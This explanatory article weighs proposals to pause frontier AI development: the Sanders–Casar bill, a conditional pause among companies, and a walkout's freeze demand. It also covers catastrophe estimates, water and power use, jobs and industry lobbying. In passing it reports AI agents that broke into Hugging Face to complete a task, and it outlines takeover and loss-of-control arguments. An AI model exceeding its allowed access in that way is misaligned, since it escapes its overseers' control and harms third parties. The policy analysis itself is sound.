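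Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Developers could keep training smaller models, and companies could apparently keep offering their existing services during the pause. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, H.R. 9442, would halt new and expanded AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards on electricity bills, the environment and public subsidies. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition to Congress that another group started on October 26, asks lawmakers to support both bills.

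The superintelligence bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and its supporters were still looking for cosponsors in late October. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, among the AI company employees who endorsed it. Cappelletti also considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the bill has not passed when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

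### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race wants a conditional pause that would depend on promises between companies, not on an act of Congress. Campbell reports that Trazzi, the group's founder, is most worried about AI that can automate AI research and improve itself. The pause would therefore stop the next frontier model but not affect existing products, small models or data centers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Some invented numbers show how a conditional promise is supposed to help. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes as follows:

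| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. A company that promises to stop only when its rival does can't end up stopping alone, the outcome worth 1, so it can make the promise without much risk.

A company that promised to pause could still get the outcome worth 4 by announcing that it had stopped and training in secret. Suppose its rival catches it with probability q and then goes back to racing. The cheating company's expected payoff is 4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word only if q is above one half. With these numbers, the pause holds if each company has a better than even chance of catching the other. A company that believed the race could kill everyone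 would be less tempted to cheat, because it would value racing alone at less than 4.

Some executives have come close to making the promise. In the findings of the data center bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Because both men's conditions include other countries, they would not be met by an agreement among American companies, which is what marches between offices in San Francisco could most plausibly produce.

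Many employees also seem to doubt that the companies can manage this alone. Nolan (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked Washington to help plan a slowdown. Government help would also solve a legal problem, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

A promise not to build "more powerful" models also requires a way to measure power. Companies can't be sure how capable a model will be before they train it, and they can argue about test results afterwards. Computing power is easier to limit, an idea that Stop the AI Race has raised. Each company could agree to cap the number of operations in any training run, and everyone would know the limit in advance.

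But a fixed limit gets weaker with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability each year, a run of 10^25 operations two years from now would produce a model that takes 4 × 10^25 today. To keep capabilities from rising, the companies would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also have to deal with computing power used after training, since a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer.

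### One training run under each proposal

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days, at a steady 10^24 operations a day. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for the chips that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, the company needs about 29,000 chips. One of the three proposals takes effect on day 50, when the company has used 5 × 10^25 operations.

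| | Walkout's freeze | Sanders–Casar bill | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training stop on day 50? | Almost certainly | Yes, the run passed the threshold on day 10 | Only if the other leading companies have stopped too |
| Who makes it stop? | Congress, presumably | Federal law, with prison terms for some violations | The company itself |
| Can the company release the half-trained model? | Unclear | Apparently not until it has federal approval | Depends on the wording of the promise |
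| Can it keep building data centers? | Unclear | Yes, unless the separate data center bill also passes | Yes |
| When can it resume? | When the public and Congress have set rules | When the new department has its staff and rules, and has given the company a charter | When the agreement ends or another company breaks it |

The answers change for a smaller model. Halfway through a planned run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a company would have used 0.6 × 10^25, and its model would still be below the bill's threshold of 10^25. The law might forbid the company from continuing because the finished model would exceed the threshold, or it might let the company stop just short of 10^25 operations and release a slightly weaker model. The walkout's demand has no threshold, so it would presumably stop both runs. The conditional pause might not stop the smaller run or any other run by a company outside the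 agreement.

Under the bill, the company stops training on the day the law takes effect, even if its foreign competitors continue. A conditional promise may have no effect for months. If four companies sign and a fifth refuses, all five can keep training without the four breaking their promise.

### The nuclear freeze

In its comparison with the Central Park rally of 1982, Irreplaceable gave a very short history in which experts called a nuclear freeze naive, the crowd gathered, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The historical record supports some of this, but the nuclear campaigners asked for something more specific than the AI campaigners did.

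Their demand came from Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recounts that Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. Both countries could have kept their existing weapons, and each would have been able to check that the other had stopped.

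Forsberg deliberately kept the proposal simple, thinking that most people avoided campaigns about a single weapon because they involved technical arguments and made demands on only one side. The simple proposal seemed to appeal to voters. In 1980 Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other local activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and it won 59% of the vote in places that Ronald Reagan carried. Later freeze measures were put to about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere they appeared. The movement brought in retired admirals, labor unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. Henry Maar, who wrote a history of the movement, considers religious groups its most important supporters, above all the Catholic bishops.

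The two governments never adopted the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in May 1983, the Senate rejected a similar measure that October, and Reagan won re-election by a landslide in 1984. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further than a freeze by eliminating a whole class of missiles, but it left most of both arsenals untouched.

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for this. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives it a large share, arguing that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiations. Others give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, and to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. These explanations are compatible, since a movement can make an agreement popular before there are two leaders willing to sign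 it. But the treaty is hard to imagine without Gorbachev, and Irreplaceable's version leaves out his role, which the movement did not control.

The larger problem with the comparison is that Forsberg asked both sides to stop, whereas the Boston organisers asked for a national freeze, and Congress can only bind companies within its jurisdiction. In that respect, the conditional pause is closer to the nuclear freeze than the walkout's demand is, because nobody has to stop alone. The Sanders–Casar bill is somewhere in between, since it would pause American development at once but also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence.

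Forsberg's demand to stop "testing, production and deployment" was simple enough to fit on a sign and precise about what a government should stop. The walkout's organisers could have made a similar demand, such as "no new training, no new releases, no new data centers". That would have been easier to turn into law, but their partner organisations might have found it harder to agree on.

### China and open-weight models

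People who oppose a freeze most often argue that China would use the time to catch up. Cappelletti says one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that the United States could slow down while China continues. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

How serious this is depends on the size of the American lead over China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If he was right, the United States could pause for some time without losing its lead, though Trump did not draw that conclusion. The evidence from late 2026 suggests a smaller lead. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese and only months behind the strongest American models. A freeze in the United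 States would not stop Chinese companies from training such models or remove the copies people have already downloaded.

A freeze that lasted until 2030 would erase a lead of a few months, and even the time it takes to set up a federal department might be enough to erase it. But China might not advance at full speed during a freeze. Companies that are behind can copy the leaders' methods and train on their outputs, and they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. The United States could also restrict China's supply of chips. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the data center bill includes a ban on exporting AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China. Neither having less to copy nor restrictions on chips would stop Chinese development altogether.

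Sanders's reply is that the two countries have to make a deal. He told Cappelletti that "Ronald Reagan, arch-conservative, was smart enough" to negotiate with Gorbachev, and added, "I think we can do that again now". People who fear loss of control have a good reason to want a deal. An AI that nobody can control would be dangerous whichever country built it, so winning the race would not make Americans safe. For the same reason, a freeze in the United States alone would not remove the danger if China kept going. The China objection is therefore strong against a long national freeze, but much weaker against a short pause or one that Chinese companies join.

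### Checking that training has stopped

A conditional pause or a treaty with China depends on each side being able to tell whether the other has stopped. Large training runs are hard to hide completely. At the speed in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips and more than nine months on 1,000. That many chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, and they come from only a few manufacturers, who know how many they have sold.

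Determining what the chips are doing is much harder. A company can use the same chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions, and the two look much alike from outside the building. Satellites can spot missile silos, and seismometers can detect underground nuclear explosions, but neither can distinguish a training run from heavy use of ChatGPT. Inspectors would need access to records inside the data center or to monitoring equipment on the chips. A company could also divide a training run among several sites. As training methods improve, a smaller and less visible group of chips can produce a dangerous model.

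A freeze would be easier to enforce within one country. Federal investigators can demand a company's records, question its engineers and bring criminal charges. A secret training run at a large company would involve many people who could report it, and the threat of 20 years in prison would give them a reason to. None of this works on a laboratory in another country. In September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a start but still far less than a verified halt.

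### Research that would not happen

A freeze would also delay any benefits the next models might bring. On September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

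Casar answered that the bill does not pause all AI, and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. His reply is fair for some kinds of research, because scientists could keep using existing models and many specialised tools are far below the threshold. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train. The walkout's demand has no such threshold, and a literal freeze on AI development would also stop the development of tools like AlphaFold.

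The reply is less convincing for general-purpose models, which have become much more useful to scientists as they have grown more capable. If a better model would have helped find a treatment two years earlier, a pause on these models would mean that some patients die waiting for it. A temporary pause delays such benefits but does not destroy them, so the harm it does depends heavily on how long it lasts, which is another reason the missing end date in the walkout's demand matters. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely the next models are to do serious harm.

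A freeze would also have a financial cost. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and says roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI. A sudden halt could therefore hurt the pensions of people who have never used a chatbot. This risk is a reason to prefer a gradual slowdown to a freeze, and also to avoid increasing investment in AI further.

### A sudden jump when the freeze ends

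The last objection is that a freeze could make AI more dangerous later. Suppose companies stop training but keep buying chips, so that the number they have doubles every year. After a two-year freeze, they would have four times as many chips as when it began and could go straight to a model four times the size. Without the freeze, they would probably have built an intermediate model first, and researchers and regulators would have had a chance to learn from its failures. Better training methods could also accumulate during the freeze if researchers keep experimenting on small models.

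This objection applies most clearly to the Sanders–Casar bill on its own and to the conditional pause, since both would halt large training runs but let construction continue. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models, although they would still need many to serve their customers. A freeze that also covered new data centers would prevent much of the build-up, so it would do more to prevent a sudden jump than a halt to training alone.

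Rules could also control how development restarts after a freeze. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company would have to submit its plans before developing a new advanced system. The department could then refuse a training run four times larger than any before it and ask for a smaller one first. The walkout's demand would allow Congress to write the same rule but wouldn't require it. An agreement between companies that simply expired would put no limits on the restart, so every signatory would have a reason to start its largest possible run the next day, before the others did.

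## The protesters' reasons and the evidence for them

On its walkout page, Irreplaceable told supporters not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for the AI industry's profit. The two signs that KQED quoted from San Francisco were about water and the power of unelected companies. The evidence for these complaints varies a lot, and the most frightening complaint is the hardest to check.

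### What the insiders said

Irreplaceable wrote that the people building AI "say it could kill us all". Some of them do say this. Irreplaceable's quotations match other accounts of the same statements, but they are short, and reading them in context sometimes changes what they support.

The September warnings began on the 8th with Jacob Coxon, who had done AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. Irreplaceable quoted his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also distinguished between them in the full posts. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival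 to be as careful. *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) quotes his prediction of superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". The prediction describes how a catastrophe might begin but doesn't show that one is likely.

Evan Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% the same night, in support of Coxon. Irreplaceable ended its quotation there. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes the next sentence, in which Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Irreplaceable therefore left out both his defence of Anthropic and his admission that it had no plan. The admission would have helped the organisers more than the percentage did, because Hubinger was well placed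 to describe the company's work.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal statement that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Six days later Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced his own departure and wrote that AI could kill everyone.

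OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's September post is consistent with a longer statement Gao made in July. There, Gao compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that because nobody will stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". So Gao wanted developers to slow down together, which is closer to the conditional pause than to a national freeze.

Irreplaceable's use of Dario Amodei is the most misleading of the set. The quoted sentence comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The next one begins "Progress will still seem fast", and Amodei later adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

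- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

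Still, Amodei's reasons for wanting more time support a freeze more than his plan does. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

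### The letter from AI employees

Many more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked for less. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter dates from July 28, six weeks before Coxon resigned, and had 1,224 signatures by the next day. Nolan put the total at more than 1,300 in early September, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put it at roughly 1,400.

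The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", which would make it possible to slow AI development later. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

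This wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. A count from the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some people who agreed with the letter will have chosen not to sign, and others may not have seen it yet. The letter is good evidence that some leaders of the top companies worry about losing control, but it doesn't reliably show how many employees share Hubinger's estimate.

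Some critics think the companies encourage such warnings because a product that might end the world sounds valuable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon doesn't fit this theory well, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. His remaining colleagues do have a financial interest, but it's far from obvious that investors pay more for a company whose own staff expect it to do harm. A stronger objection is that sincere people can be wrong, and AI researchers who work with others who share their fears may be wrong in the same direction.

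### What the estimates rest on

Estimates of the chance of extinction, such as Hubinger's, are personal judgments about a chain of events, because there are no past cases to calculate it from, as there are for house fires. AI researchers call these estimates p(doom). Some use "doom" to mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control.

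The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, lays out the chain explicitly. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue for it in four steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.
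2. A superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, because people want AI that can finish long and difficult tasks.
3. With current methods, its goals will very likely differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. A system that is far more capable than people and has the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Two people who agree on every published experiment could still differ widely on the chance that AI kills everyone, because the estimate depends heavily on each judgment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 50% chance that it then has dangerously wrong goals, and a 40% chance that such a system kills everyone. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or 10%. If the other person gives 20%, 20% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.4%, which is 25 times smaller.

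Researchers who reject the high estimates mostly dispute one of these links. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the first. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that making language models larger will not be nearly enough, and that futurists have promised self-improving machines since the 1960s. The last argument is weak, since engineers sometimes achieve what earlier ones only predicted. His stronger point is that nobody has demonstrated the whole process.

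Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is already superhuman in parts of mathematics and that it helps to build its successors. But he expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which each gain runs into human bottlenecks, limited computing power and the models' remaining weaknesses in intuition and creativity. He thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. Gary Marcus, another AI researcher, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human.

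In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a rival species. They argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that people can keep control of it even without perfect alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both points, along with the idea that AI progress has a strict speed limit. Evidence about speed can help settle part of this disagreement, but it can't show what goals a system more capable than people would have.

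The two sides draw different conclusions even from the same incident. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" and worries about what a stronger group would do. Lambert sees them as agents that were trying to finish a task and used skills nobody knew they had. Both descriptions may be accurate. An agent that breaks into another company to complete its task is out of control, whatever its motives, but it is quite different from one that wants to get rid of people.

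### How the estimates compare

Survey estimates are lower than those in the September posts. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The respondents knew AI well, but that doesn't make them good forecasters, and they answered before ChatGPT changed many people's expectations.

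Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under slow and fast AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

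| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 (Axios) | All humans die | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate (Bensinger and colleagues) | AI wipes out humanity | Next 20 years | 10% |
| Typical AI researcher, 2022 (Nolan) | Extinction or something similarly severe | Not stated | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 5% |
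| Median expert, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 1% |

Hubinger's figure is at least twice the panel's figure for rapid progress, although it refers to a much worse outcome and a much shorter period. Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers any number a wild guess. Hinton also said in 2024 that the existential threat was above 50%, so one person's estimate can vary greatly from one occasion to another.

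Even the lower estimates imply many expected deaths. Ten percent of humanity is about 820 million people. A 1% chance of losing that many by 2030, the estimate under rapid progress, is equivalent to 8.2 million expected deaths, and the 0.08% chance under slow progress is equivalent to about 650,000. A protester could therefore reject Hubinger's 10% and still think that the companies should be more careful. The benefit of a freeze depends on how much of this risk it removes. If an American freeze removed only a tenth because development continued elsewhere, it would prevent about 820,000 expected deaths under rapid progress and 65,000 under slow progress, though all these figures rest on guesses.

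The same panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts most often expected an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. If AI does serious harm in the next few years, an event of this kind is far more likely than extinction, and inspectors, insurers and courts know how to deal with such events.

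### Newer evidence that progress has sped up

The experts answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings. Since the rally, evidence has accumulated that the rapid scenario deserves more weight.

METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, the mechanism Coxon, Gao and Amodei had warned about.

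This counts against the view that AI cannot yet contribute much to its own development. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's view that the gains would be real but limited, because a doubling is not explosive growth. Well-specified tasks also have a clear measure of success, which much research lacks. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That judgment was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

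The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) went further the same day. All the forecasters who worked on it now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast and METR's assessment should not count as fully independent findings.

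The group has had to move its dates before, and its previous forecasts had longer timelines. But others also expect fast growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert that spring expected AI to go from completing 1.5-hour software tasks 80% of the time in April to completing 3.4-hour tasks at the same rate by the end of 2026.

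In November, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, gave a still more alarming estimate. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI will keep people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or harmed in some lesser way. Wilkins replied that a person who believed this would not stay on the board. That is a fair challenge to Christiano's conduct, though someone might join a board to make a company safer, and it doesn't affect whether the estimate is right.

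The November evidence strengthens the protesters' argument about time. If the dangerous systems could arrive in 2027 or 2028, Irreplaceable's original plan for binding rules by 2030 was too slow, and the group was right to look for something faster. The evidence is much less informative about whether those systems will have lethal goals, which most of the disagreement is about.

### Water and electricity

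The slogan "Water For People, Not Data Centers" implies that people and data centers compete for water. They do in some towns, but data centers use a small share of the country's water.

Many data centers consume water directly by evaporating it on site to cool their chips. They also consume it indirectly, because power plants lose water when they generate the electricity that data centers buy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and about 211 billion gallons indirectly. Both figures cover all data centers, including those that handle email, banking and video, so AI was responsible for only part of this water use.

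US golf courses watered their grass with about 550 billion gallons in 2020, according to a survey by the Golf Course Superintendents Association of America. That is more than 30 times what all data centers use directly, and more than twice their direct and indirect use combined. The US Geological Survey estimated that irrigation, most of it on farms, consumed about 73 billion gallons a day in 2015. At that rate, irrigation uses as much water in six hours as the data centers used directly in all of 2023.

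These totals are several years old, and the industry has grown quickly since. Shehabi and colleagues expected data centers' electricity use to rise from 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 325 and 580 in 2028. If each unit of electricity still took as much water to produce, indirect use would rise to between 390 and 695 billion gallons, and the upper figure would exceed what the golf courses used. The real number will probably be lower, because wind and solar power need very little water. Estimates of indirect use also depend heavily on how much reservoir evaporation researchers attribute to hydroelectric power.

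But national totals are a poor guide to conditions in a particular town. A data center draws on one local supply, often the treated drinking water of a small city, and water saved in another region doesn't replenish it. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, The Oregonian reported the following year. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 were in places that already had high water stress.

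The local problem can be worse in hot weather, when data centers use more water. Suppose a town of 30,000 people uses 3 million gallons a day, and a new data center uses 1 million on an average day but 3 million in a heat wave. The data center adds a third to the town's demand over the year but doubles it on the hottest days, so the town may need larger pipes and a larger treatment plant just to meet demand for a few weeks each summer.

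A company can avoid much of this by cooling with air, recirculating water in a closed loop, or using treated wastewater. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, so it moves part of the water use to a power plant, which may be in a wetter or drier place. The sign is therefore a reasonable demand in a town with a strained water supply, but it is wrong about the scale of the problem nationally.

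Electricity is the bigger national issue. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Shehabi and colleagues projected a share of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. On the grid that PJM operates in 13 mostly eastern states and Washington, DC, power plants receive payments for being available when demand is high. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion in payments for 2025–2026 to data centers. Customers cover these payments through their bills.

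Higher demand doesn't always raise electricity prices. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, since utilities could spread the fixed cost of their wires and plants over more sales. This effect depends on the grid having spare capacity. When capacity runs short, as it has on the PJM grid, new customers make power more expensive for everyone unless regulators charge those customers for expanding the grid.

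In *Think people hate AI now?*, Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) point out that most people dislike data centers even though the centers have little material effect on them. The three expect jobs to matter more.

### Jobs

Irreplaceable wrote that AI companies are "destroying jobs". The best evidence suggests that AI has made it harder for some young people to find work, but doesn't show widespread job losses so far.

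The strongest study supporting the protesters' case is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their data are monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compared workers of different ages within the same firms. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

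The comparison within firms matters because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. A firm in trouble would presumably have cut its less exposed jobs too, so the study rules out much of this alternative explanation. It does not rule out all of it, because a firm may have hired too many young programmers, but not too many other workers, during the pandemic. A relative fall of 13% also does not mean that employers dismissed 13% of these workers. If employers hire fewer graduates, the number of young employees falls as the existing ones get older.

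Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They measured which tasks people use AI for and matched this to a monthly government survey of households. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in one of these occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in good news about jobs, which makes the finding about young people somewhat more credible.

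Employers report even smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. In the United States, where about 160 million people have jobs, a cut of that size would mean roughly 1.1 million fewer jobs. For comparison, more than 5 million Americans leave or lose a job in a normal month.

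Evidence from Denmark, which keeps unusually complete records, is similar. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official data on their earnings and hours. They found no significant effect on either by the end of 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Danish workers may differ from American ones, and an average can hide losses among people looking for their first job.

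All four studies cover a period before the models of summer and autumn 2026, so they may already understate AI's effect on jobs. Jackson and colleagues agreed in August that mass unemployment had not arrived, but thought that current models were good enough to replace people in some jobs. They quote Bill Gates's prediction that "many jobs will disappear forever", with customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the first. The companies also expect their models to do much of the world's paid work. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that the potential market for its products was worth more than $30 trillion, a figure it based on the work its models could take over. Companies use such figures to impress investors, but students who hear them have reason to worry about their careers.

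The evidence therefore supports what the students at SUNY Purchase and Fordham said about entry-level jobs better than it supports Irreplaceable's general claim. The group could more easily have defended the claim that AI is making it harder for young workers to get hired, though even the evidence for that comes mainly from a few occupations.

### "We Didn't Elect Big Tech"

The sign's complaint is that AI companies make decisions that would normally need public consent, although its words are literally true of every private company. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, and it was still investigating such incidents, although it had paused some training because of them. If the insiders are right about the danger, a few executives were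 accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

The companies also spend money to influence elected officials. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million as individuals, not on OpenAI's behalf. The group favours light national rules over a variety of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress.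 The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Protesters may prefer these aims, but Anthropic is unelected too. Direct lobbying costs much less than elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, but it also has many interests besides AI.

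These sums are large for a single issue but small beside American election spending overall. The federal campaigns of 2022 cost almost $9 billion, so $125 million would have been about 1.4% of the total. The money can matter more than that share suggests, because a super PAC can concentrate it on a few low-turnout primaries, and other candidates will notice. The spending shows an attempt to buy influence, but to show that the attempt worked, a critic would have to find votes or laws that changed because of it.

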